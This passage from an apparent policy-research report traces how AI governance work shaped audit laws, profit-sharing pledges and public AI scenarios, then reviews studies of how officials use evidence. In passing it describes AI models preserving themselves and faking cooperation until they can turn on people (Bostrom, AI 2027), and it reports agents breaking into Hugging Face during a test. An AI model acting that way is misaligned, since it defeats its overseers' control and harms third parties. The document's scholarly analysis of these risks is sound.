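The best evidence of influence concerns SB 813. In 2025 Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told expert advisers to Governor Newsom that its model drew inspiration from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later paper in which Hadfield and Clark developed their proposal. Hadfield then promoted the bill with Fathom's Andrew Freedman, and the notes to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Private Governance* describe it as the pair's joint proposal. The claim that Hadfield and Clark's research influenced the bill passes a hoop test and nearly passes a smoking-gun test, because Fathom named the paper while the bill was at an early stage.

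Fathom had a reason to cite respected scholars, since their support could win votes, but it also credited other sources. Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* describes the railway companies that created North America's time zones in 1883, engineers who set internet standards, opinion polls, workshops and advisers on the law of negligence. By his account, regulatory markets addressed one worry, that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The paper was therefore at most a contributory cause of the bill, and it shaped the first draft more than the law. Of the five steps in the 2020 scheme, the signed text keeps only parts of the second and fifth, the official approval of verifiers and the power to remove them.

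The link from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* to any of these laws is much weaker. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a 2024 Anthropic post on third-party testing and Amodei's June 2026 call for compulsory audits, but it cites none of the three early papers. Clark was at Anthropic by then and may have brought his ideas there, though the analysis does not connect him to either text. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, credits the governor's expert panel in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

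Illinois lawmakers would probably have found the idea of an outside audit without the papers of 2020, because they had a closer model in an earlier version of California's SB 53. That version would have required a yearly independent audit, given the auditor access to necessary materials, and sent the results to the attorney general. California removed those clauses before passing the bill. Illinois then passed a law that largely mirrors SB 53 but adds an audit requirement. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accounting. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the audit requirement to audits of online content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

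The papers might have helped more if someone had done the work they recommended. California's legislators removed audit duties from several bills before 2026. The committee's analysis suggests that the main obstacle was that no framework established who could conduct audits, what standards they would use, and how the audits would be kept independent. Brundage and colleagues had asked for a task force on much the same problems six years earlier.

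### What became of profit-sharing

*Democratising AI* (2023) presented the Windfall Clause as a middle way between taxation and leaving profits with the companies, but still as something firms might adopt in future.

In March 2019, nine months before O'Keefe and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI made a related promise. It created a "capped-profit" company that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved anything more for the non-profit that controlled it. The paper therefore could not have caused the cap, although earlier conversations could have influenced both. O'Keefe's contact address on the paper was at OpenAI.

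In October 2025, OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the public lost from this change depends on how successful the company becomes. Under a cap, almost all the gains from extreme success would go to the non-profit, while under the new arrangement most go to other shareholders. The foundation's stake could still yield more than the Windfall Clause. If OpenAI earned the $5 trillion in the paper's example and the foundation still held 26 per cent, its share of the profits would be $1.3 trillion, against $488 billion under the Clause. But new share issues can shrink the stake, and the foundation's board decides how to spend the money, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted windfall profits distributed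 by bodies that people around the world would accept as legitimate.

### Why audits advanced

A legislature can force a company to accept an auditor, but companies had to adopt the Windfall Clause voluntarily. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since persuading a few companies seemed easier than persuading a parliament. But it also meant that nobody outside the companies could put the clause into effect, and a company that signed alone would have to explain to investors why its rivals had not.

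Cost is a less obvious explanation, because a company owes nothing under the Clause until it becomes extremely profitable, whereas it pays for audits every year. But people invest in AI companies partly in the hope of such profits. By the paper's estimate, raising the chance of a windfall from 1 to 20 per cent raises the expected cost from $649 million to $13 billion, and an earlier windfall would raise it further. The promise was cheapest when few people took the prospect of a windfall seriously, and each advance in AI made the Clause harder to sign. Audits cost little for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. The trade association TechNet, however, opposed SB 813.

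The auditing proposal could therefore still be useful when a legislature became interested six years later, but the Windfall Clause had to be in force before the profits were in sight.

Organised support helped auditing in California. Fathom sponsored SB 813 through more than a year of amendments, and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) wrote in favour of both Californian bills. Researchers refined the Windfall Clause, but it had no comparable campaign. Sponsorship is also partly a result of an idea's prospects, because advocates choose causes they think they can win.

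The accidents of 2026 explain less than they seem to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack could not have caused Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May and the governor signed days before it happened. It could have helped SB 813, which passed its final legislative vote on 30 August, and McNerney cited that week's news about dangerous AI when the governor signed the bill. But Fathom had sponsored SB 813 since 2025, before the accidents. The accidents are a more plausible cause of the companies' September promises, since Amodei and the White House acted after a summer of bad news.

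Auditing also had precedents that legislators already understood. American public companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and Congress created a board to inspect the auditors after the Enron scandal of 2001. An amendment to SB 813 in July 2026 reserved a seat on the proposed commission for an accountant, before legislators dropped the commission. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cites another financial model, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It also notes that an appeals court ruled against that body in 2024 for expelling a firm without enough government oversight, so familiar precedents can bring legal problems. O'Keefe and colleagues could offer only ordinary corporate giving and stock options as parallels for the Windfall Clause, which they called "somewhat unprecedented".

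These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them. It would be easier to tell which factors mattered if a company had signed a Windfall Clause under pressure from its staff, or if a state had passed an audit law with no precedent to copy.

### The ideas nobody adopted

People who study the influence of research usually start with a law or a company policy and look for the research behind it. The chip controls, the 2023 executive order and the safety frameworks attract attention because somebody acted. Drawing conclusions from cases chosen for their results is selection bias.

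In a hypothetical case, researchers publish 100 proposals. Governments would have adopted ten of them anyway, and the research leads them to adopt two more. An evaluator who studies the 12 adopted proposals will find an earlier paper for each and may credit research with all 12. Research caused only two of the adoptions, so the chance that a given paper made the difference was one in 50.

The bias also distorts advice about how to be influential. Researchers on both auditing and the Windfall Clause published early, worked with well-connected colleagues and included people from AI companies. Someone who looked only at auditing might conclude that these features lead to success, but we can learn little from them until we know how many failures share them too.

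Failures are also harder to study, because a company that decides against a promise seldom explains why, while a sponsor who wins has a reason to describe where the idea came from, as Fathom did. We do not know whether any company's board ever discussed the Windfall Clause.

One remedy is to choose the proposals before knowing what happened to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* would make a convenient sample because it ends with ten recommendations, all from April 2020. It recommended that developers run red-team exercises, which later became routine, and that a developer measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. An evaluator could follow all ten, ask what would have happened to each without the report, and count the ones that had no effect.

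The evaluator would also need to choose the end date carefully. By the end of 2025, California had removed audit requirements from one bill after another, so outside audits of frontier developers would have looked as unsuccessful as the Windfall Clause. The Clause may yet find a sponsor if AI profits grow large enough to worry legislators, though by then they might prefer a tax.

A failed proposal can still be useful. Jade Leung, one of the British taskforce's recruits, had helped write the Windfall Clause paper, and part of the paper's value could lie in what she learned while working on it, though nobody can say how much.

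## Public scenarios and unintended effects

The Windfall Clause asked companies for one specific promise, but some of the most widely read work on AI strategy describes what advanced AI could do, and how soon, and leaves readers to decide how to respond. This work is meant to change both public belief and leaders' agendas, mostly through the slow process that Weiss called enlightenment.

A leader's decision depends on what she expects to happen, what she wants, and what she thinks her rivals will do. A scenario can change what she expects but has little effect on what she wants. After reading that AI will soon transform warfare, one official may press for safety rules and another may ask for a larger weapons budget. The scenario's writer cannot control how officials react, and some reactions may increase the danger.

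### Three pictures of the future

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered machines that greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine need not share human values. Almost any goal also gives a machine reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. It might cooperate while it is weak and turn on people once they can no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. If one project got far enough ahead, its machine could determine the world's future. Bostrom concluded that researchers had to learn to control such machines before anybody built one, and he wanted developers to collaborate for the benefit of humanity.

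Nick Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that he had imagined an earlier version of himself as the reader, and he suspected that this audience was small. But the book became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its team working on the control of superhuman systems. He extrapolated two trends. Developers were using about three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms were making each unit of that power about three times as effective, so the effective total grew roughly tenfold a year. He thought that if this continued, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and millions of copies could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less.

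Aschenbrenner believed that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and at AI companies, understood what was coming. Much of the essay covers matters that concern Washington, such as Chinese espionage, electricity supply and military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should.

The third work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. It has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI systems that only seem loyal kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI.

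The team stated that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was predictive accuracy. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It wanted to start a broad conversation and planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios.

### OpenAI's founders and Bostrom's book

People who claim that a work influenced a leader often don't distinguish between her reading it, repeating its ideas, and acting on it. Reading is the easiest to document, because leaders like to recommend books. Repetition is harder to interpret, because she may have got the same ideas from somebody else. To show that she acted on the work, we need to identify a decision she would probably not have made without it.

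Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, but an endorsement shows little about what a reader took from a book. In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage complained that people often misrepresented the ideas of both Bostrom and his admirers.

There is better evidence for Sam Altman, OpenAI's other best-known founder. In a blog post on machine intelligence, Altman (2015) called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also repeated one of the book's main arguments, that a machine might wipe people out without wishing them harm because its goals could require resources that people were using. He compared this to washing bacteria off our hands.

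On 25 May 2015, three months after the post, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Emails released by OpenAI show that in November he planned for the new organisation's bylaws to require board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The organisation launched in December.

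Altman had therefore read Bostrom's book and repeated its ideas before starting a project to build the machines it warned about. But in his email he gave Google as the reason and did not mention Bostrom. Musk was also worried about Google. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, and that June Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. Both events took place before Bostrom's book was published.

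OpenAI's founders had a fear of a single winner close to Bostrom's, but they drew a different lesson from it. When OpenAI launched, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, and Altman said he wanted AI to be available to everyone and not to "a single entity" with vast power. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, quoted both remarks in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and objected that if powerful AI turned out to be hard to control, openness would let the most careless developer set the pace.

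Bostrom's book probably strengthened Altman's belief that superhuman machines were possible and dangerous. There is much better evidence, from the founders' own statements, that Google's lead made them start a company. If the book and Google's lead were both necessary, the book was a contributory cause in Mayne's sense. But Musk's earlier warnings suggest that he, at least, did not need it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

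Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on relations with China. The leading recommendation in the commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months earlier, had also described a government-led effort to reach AGI before China and compared it with the building of the atomic bomb.

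The timing and the wording are the main evidence that he influenced the commission, and neither is strong. Altman had made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project in 2015, nine years before the essay. It is the first example most Americans would think of for a secret and expensive race to a weapon, much as 16 nm was the obvious cut-off in the chip controls.

Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to combine their work in one project behind military-grade security, whereas the commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI and cloud-computing companies and give their supplies top priority in defence procurement. Commissioner Jacob Helberg explained the recommendation to Reuters by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power, a view someone could hold without having read anything about AGI.

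The essay had readers close to power. Ivanka Trump was one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #117*, but she held no office in 2024, and her interest shows nothing about the commission. Drafts of the recommendation, or a commissioner's account of its origin, would be far better evidence.

The commission can only advise Congress, so even proof that it had copied Aschenbrenner would not show that he had changed policy. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but it was meant to apply AI to scientific research, not to build AGI.

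### The vice president's answer

On 15 May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* published a long conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance later that month, Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He did not give the title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

In the exchange, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Vance first said he was worried about the collapse of cybersecurity, including the safety of bank accounts, and about AI disrupting communications in space. He mentioned the paper only after that. News reports have since joined the two statements. The Croatian news site tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that Vance admitted he had read the scenario and that it all seriously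 worried him. Vance himself connected the worry to hacking and satellites, which he could have learned about from any intelligence briefing.

Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Vance might accept a joint pause. A supporter of the scenario could fairly count it as progress that a vice president treated a pause as an open question. But Vance gave the race with China as a reason not to pause, while Kokotajlo and colleagues had presented that race as the source of the danger.

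Vance did not sound more worried about loss of control a year later. In an interview published on 18 June 2026 and transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he talked about AI's effects on jobs, inequality and surveillance. He suggested that AI executives had an incentive to make frightening forecasts as "viral marketing". The omission of loss of control is weak evidence because the interviewer had asked about jobs, although Vance raised surveillance without being prompted. He has also told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the administration is ensuring American dominance over China in AI, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*.

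So Vance read the scenario, may have taken some ideas from it, and has not publicly linked any decision to it.

The podcast page *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* describes Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, as taking scenarios like *AI 2027* seriously while preferring managed competition to either an arms race or a grand bargain. He had left office before *AI 2027* appeared, so even if it changed his mind, he no longer had the power to act on it.

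### Warnings that encourage a race

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called part of this problem an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information. One type, the attention hazard, arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea that others could have found but had not yet taken seriously.

Warnings about superintelligence carry this hazard because they usually contain two claims, that the technology is dangerous and that it will give its owner a decisive advantage. Some readers believe only the second. Others believe both and conclude that the safest course is for their own side to build it first.

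The history of the original Manhattan Project includes good evidence of this effect. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt replied in October that he had found the information so important that he had set up a board to investigate. Because Roosevelt himself linked his action to the warning, nobody has to infer the link from dates or phrases. But the board moved slowly, and a British report in 1941 did more to start full-scale work on the bomb.

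By that standard, the case against *Superintelligence* is moderate. Altman named the book and acted soon afterwards, but gave another reason for doing so. The case against *Situational Awareness* is weaker because no comparable statement links it to the commission.

Blaming an author for such effects requires meeting the same conditions as giving credit. A critic has to show that the race would have been slower without the work, and that a slower race would have been safer. Google was already far ahead in 2015, and might have built similar systems later and more quietly. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT intensified the competition, but it also prompted the British government to start testing advanced models.

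A warning can increase risk even if it makes most of its readers more cautious, so counting those readers is not enough to judge its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 influential people read a warning. It makes 95 of them more careful, and each lowers the risk by one unit. The other five start or finance rival projects, and each raises the risk by 20 units, so the overall risk rises by five units.

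Bostrom did not endorse the strategy OpenAI's founders had announced. In a 2017 article on openness in AI development, he judged that publishing safety methods and goals would probably help. But he warned that sharing source code and scientific results could make the competition so close that any developer who delayed for safety would lose.

Aschenbrenner was less sympathetic to this worry. He thought that once both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. He therefore considered a treaty unrealistic and wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to use some of it for safety work. But his forecast of a race could help cause one, and if everyone prepares for a race, readers cannot test whether it was inevitable.

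Kokotajlo and colleagues had said that they were predicting, not advising, which answers the charge that they recommended a race. But authors who hope leaders will read their work still have to consider how leaders will react. In 2026 most of the team did publish a recommendation.

### A plan to slow down

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, three of whom also wrote *AI 2027* with him, still think that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that the race could easily kill everyone. Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction" (*AI 2040* launch post).

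In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so that each government can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. The states also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which a country that breaks the deal risks losing the computers that run its AI.

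AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses a story partly to test its own advice. It argues that most proposals for AI policy fall apart when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success, an exercise it calls "scenario scrutiny". It compares this exercise to American war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the war. But writers who test their own plan also decide how everyone in the story behaves. In this story the two rival governments agree to the deal, which is probably the hardest step, and AI Futures Project says it does not expect this to happen.

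Semafor's *View* made a similar criticism, comparing the sudden appearance of cooperative world leaders to a fairy tale. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040* thread doubted that politicians would be persuaded by anything so far from their usual concerns.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that he aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped people with more political skill would turn it into something compelling. His theory of impact depends on a crisis. According to tportal, he expects an American president to panic about AI one day, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander proposes a more modest use for Plan A, as a minimum standard for voters to judge politicians' plans against.

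Plan A also revives the openness that Alexander criticised in 2015. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely with no limit on how fast others could advance, while Plan A would publish the research so that governments could enforce a limit. If governments adopted the openness and the deal then collapsed, many more developers would be close to superintelligence than before. Plan A's supplements discuss possible cheating and the decline of the deal, but a government could still copy only the parts it liked.

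No government had adopted the plan by December 2026, but that is too early to judge it if Kokotajlo is right about how it will be used.

### Forecasts that turn out to be wrong

Readers naturally took the date in the title of *AI 2027* as its forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings. The year 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the most likely year can come before the median.

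| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 18% | 33% |
| 2028 | 14% | 47% |
| 2029 | 10% | 57% |
| 2030 or later | 43% | 100% |

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2029. These numbers imply about a two-in-three chance that 2027 ends without AGI. If it does, a politician who remembers only the title would conclude that the forecast had failed.

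The same team has since moved its dates back. In September 2025 Kokotajlo thought AGI could arrive by 2029 (*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*), and in *AI 2040* superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the deal. The central mechanism of *AI 2027* has held up better. In the story, AI doubles the pace of the leading company's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. Anthropic reported a similar doubling to regulators in November 2026, although it measured progress differently.

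A missed date harms this route more than it would harm a draft law, because a scenario works only by changing what people believe. An official who used political capital to act on a warning will be slower to act on the next one, and she may also discount researchers who never made the mistake. Opponents of regulation can cite the missed date for years, and they would do so even if governments had prevented superintelligence from arriving in 2030 through a deal like Plan A.

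By then, readers may already have acted on the forecast. The physicists who alarmed Roosevelt in 1939 feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, left when he learned that it would not, and almost nobody followed him.

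## Experiments and citation studies on how officials use research

We can't test whether Roosevelt would have set up his advisory committee on uranium in 1939 without Einstein's letter. Even a perfectly documented case shows only that research mattered once, and a funder choosing between projects needs to know how often it matters.

Investigators who follow every proposal in a large group, including those that nobody adopted, can calculate a success rate. If they also choose at random which officials hear about the research, they can compare those officials with the rest to estimate the average effect of hearing about it, though not the effect on any one official. Most such experiments come from local government and overseas aid, where many officials face similar choices.

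### Telling Brazilian mayors about tax reminders

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a Brazilian association of municipalities that trains mayors at a convention every four years. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending in 2016 to a 45-minute session. A local presenter described studies in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payment by about 12 per cent on the main estimate. Each mayor who came received a printed summary.

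Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81 per cent of them. About 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the share sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. Comparing them with the other mayors would have mixed the effect of the session with existing differences between the mayors. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and divided the difference by the difference in attendance. The estimated effect of 10.3 points among those who attended is equivalent to about 3.8 points among all those invited, or one extra municipality for every 26 invitations. With a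 standard error of 5.3 points, the true effect of attending could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to 21 points.

Some mayors may have responded to learning that reminder letters existed, or to a recommendation from famous universities, rather than to the evidence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group heard the recommendation without the studies. But beliefs did change. Officials in the municipalities whose mayors attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20 per cent closer to the research figure. This was true of tax staff as well as mayors, so the information had spread within the town halls.

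In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much such a programme would raise children's test scores where they worked. They could then see the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of them did not change their guess.

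The officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less than the sample sizes justified. One study had nearly 11 times as many participants as another. Under simple assumptions, Bayes' theorem implies that officials should have given it nearly 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier opinions, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

### American cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examines 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. Because the cities tested the changes on their own residents, officials had less reason to doubt that the results applied to them than they would with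 a study from another country. City staff also helped design the messages, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began.

DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year asking every city department involved whether it had used the new version after the trial. The cities had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27 per cent).

| Comparison | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
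|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message / message was new | 67% | 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% | 17% |
| Clear improvement / no improvement or worse | 30% | 25% |
| Original staff contact still there / gone | 33% | 19% |
| Larger city / smaller city | 32% | 22% |

Only the first difference is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. Trials were not randomly assigned to modify an existing message, so some hidden difference between the departments could explain that difference. But the gap was still 60 points after DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city and controlled for policy area, type of message and staff seniority.

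They attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already mails a notice has a budget for it and an employee whose job is to send it, so it can adopt the better version by changing some words. When the notice was new, the city had to create that routine, and most cities stopped sending any notice. City employees who were asked what would most help them adopt successful messages rated priority from their leaders as a key factor and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest.

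Inertia reduced the benefit to the cities. The outcomes they cared about, such as the share of people paying on time, improved by an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 2.70 points if the cities had adopted every effective message. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had persuaded a larger share of the municipalities already sending reminders than of the others, although another model could explain the pattern.

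### Policy briefs and officials' beliefs

Most research institutes cannot get 45 minutes with a mayor, so they write policy briefs, short summaries for busy readers. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues tested a brief in a randomised trial, reported in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* They emailed 75,000 people on the mailing lists of development agencies, and about one per cent responded, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do policy briefs change beliefs?* (2015). An officer of one of the organisations behind the trial acknowledged on the website Research to Action (2012) that the readers had chosen to take part, were highly educated and were interested in the subject.

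*What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013) reported that the brief it studied helped some readers form an opinion, but found no evidence that it changed existing opinions. If that holds more widely, briefs are most useful on subjects new to their readers. Many questions about advanced AI were new to most officials in 2023, and fewer are now.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) describes experiments run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers, practitioners and researchers predicted the effects of development programmes, then saw the results of real evaluations. Before seeing any results, the policymakers were the most optimistic and certain, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Participants as a whole changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also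 paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

The Brazilian officials were also insensitive to sample size. Neglect of uncertainty is therefore better supported than the preference for good news, which Hjort and colleagues tested for and did not find.

Officials also consider who is making a recommendation. In Vivalt, Coville and Kc's *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers chose between hypothetical school programmes. They would accept a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. This supports Dafoe's view that a trusted adviser is valuable apart from any written findings, though the policymakers' choices had no real consequences for them.

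### What a citation proves

Experiments need officials who agree to take part, so researchers who want to cover whole governments count citations instead, often with Overton, a database launched in 2019. Overton searches policy documents for references to scholarly papers and to other policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that it holds about 17.5 million documents, of which only 7.7 per cent contain references to scholarly work.

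Citation by policymakers is rare for papers too. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) covers 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019, of which 3.9 per cent had been cited in at least one policy document. The share was 6.5 per cent for papers from 2010 and 0.8 per cent for those from 2019, probably because the later papers had less time to be cited. An evaluator who checks an AI governance paper after two years will therefore usually find no policy citations, even if the paper later becomes influential. The share was also higher for journal articles (4.4 per cent) than for conference papers (0.4 per cent), the form in which computer scientists publish much of their work on AI.

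The largest study of AI policy is *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They collected nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million links from those documents to the articles they cited. They sorted the links into four pathways by whether the influence was direct or indirect and whether there was a reinforcement effect. In an indirect pathway, for example, a ministry might cite a report from an international organisation, which in turn cites a researcher's paper.

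Cao and colleagues found that indirect influence was an important way for research to affect policy, and that intergovernmental organisations were key intermediaries. Articles from EU countries mainly informed policymaking by the EU and those organisations, while American articles informed policymaking at home and abroad. An evaluator who searches only national documents will miss part of this influence. A researcher in a small country may reach her own government most easily through an international body.

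A citation does not show that anybody used the research. *From Evidence to Impact* examined clinical guidelines for diabetes and found many "token citations", which formally reference a paper without otherwise using its content, and many "hidden citations", where the text draws on a paper without citing it. Both problems are probably worse in politics than in medicine, where guidelines are supposed to rest on evidence and have space for references.

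The 2023 executive order on AI probably drew on research without citing it. It repeated an unusual phrase about deception and obfuscation from *Frontier AI Regulation* or a source they share, and a search for citations would have missed this. Statutes also seldom cite research, so evidence of its use has to come from committee reports, consultation responses and earlier drafts.

A citation may also reflect the fame of a paper or its author. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) examined nearly 150,000 articles and found that citations by other scholars were the strongest positive influence on citations in policy documents. Mentions in news stories and blogs also helped. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) found that a small group of scientists dominated the 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations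 cited, though less so in emerging areas such as AI governance. An official may cite a well-known author to lend authority to a policy she has already chosen, as in Weiss's political and tactical models.

A citation is usually what Collier calls a "straw in the wind", meaning weak evidence whether it is present or absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper that shaped a policy has a 50 per cent chance of being cited in it, and a prominent paper that did not shape it has a 25 per cent chance. Someone who was 25 per cent confident that the paper shaped the policy should become 40 per cent confident if it is cited and 18 per cent confident if it is not. Citation counts are better for comparing large groups of papers, where these errors partly cancel out, than for judging a single paper.

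Even perfect citation data would leave out much of what drives AI policy. In *Policy-driven innovation*, Cruz Romero and Stahlschmidt (2026) conclude that geopolitical and strategic decisions made outside academia heavily influence AI development, and that existing data cannot fully describe the links between research and policy.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The Brazilian experiment met nearly all of Weiss's conditions for research to change a decision directly. The mayors wanted more tax revenue, the letters were cheap and had worked in several trials, and a mayor who regretted the policy could stop it the next year. Almost none of this applies to licensing AI developers or restricting chip sales. Nobody has run a trial of licensing, officials disagree about its purpose, only a few people decide, and companies lobby them. The figures of 10.3 points and 27 per cent are therefore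 weak evidence of an AI strategy paper's chance of success.

Some studies examine larger decisions. Rao, for example, compares 128 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes with annual spending on those programmes to see whether governments spend more on the ones that work. AI strategy has no comparable record to study, because governments have made few decisions about it and have evaluated hardly any of them.

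Organisational inertia plausibly carries over to AI governance, since it comes from how offices work and has little to do with what a letter says. The AI governance cases fit this fairly well. The chip controls extended tools that officials had already used against Huawei, and the executive order relied on the Defense Production Act. In California, legislators kept removing audit duties while nobody had established who could carry out the audits. The British institute is an apparent exception because the government created it within months, but the prime minister had made it a priority, which is what the city employees said they lacked. These cases were chosen after the fact and for other reasons, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

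Researchers may therefore do better to look for an existing form, budget or legal power that their proposal could fit into than to make the evidence for it slightly stronger. However, this advice favours modest proposals over the new institutions that advanced AI may require.

Officials probably neglect uncertainty in AI research too, and this could do more harm. Estimates of a reminder letter's effect vary within a fairly narrow range, while forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. An official who ignores the range will treat a guess as a firm date, as many readers did with the title of *AI 2027*. Trust in advisers may also matter more in AI, because officials with no measured effects to compare have little to rely on besides an adviser's judgement.

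It is much less clear how officials respond to bad news. Vivalt and Coville's participants were judging programmes meant to help people, so good news meant that a programme worked. Much AI governance research consists of warnings. Neither experiment tested whether officials discount warnings as well, or whether a frightening result holds their attention better than a mediocre result from a school programme.

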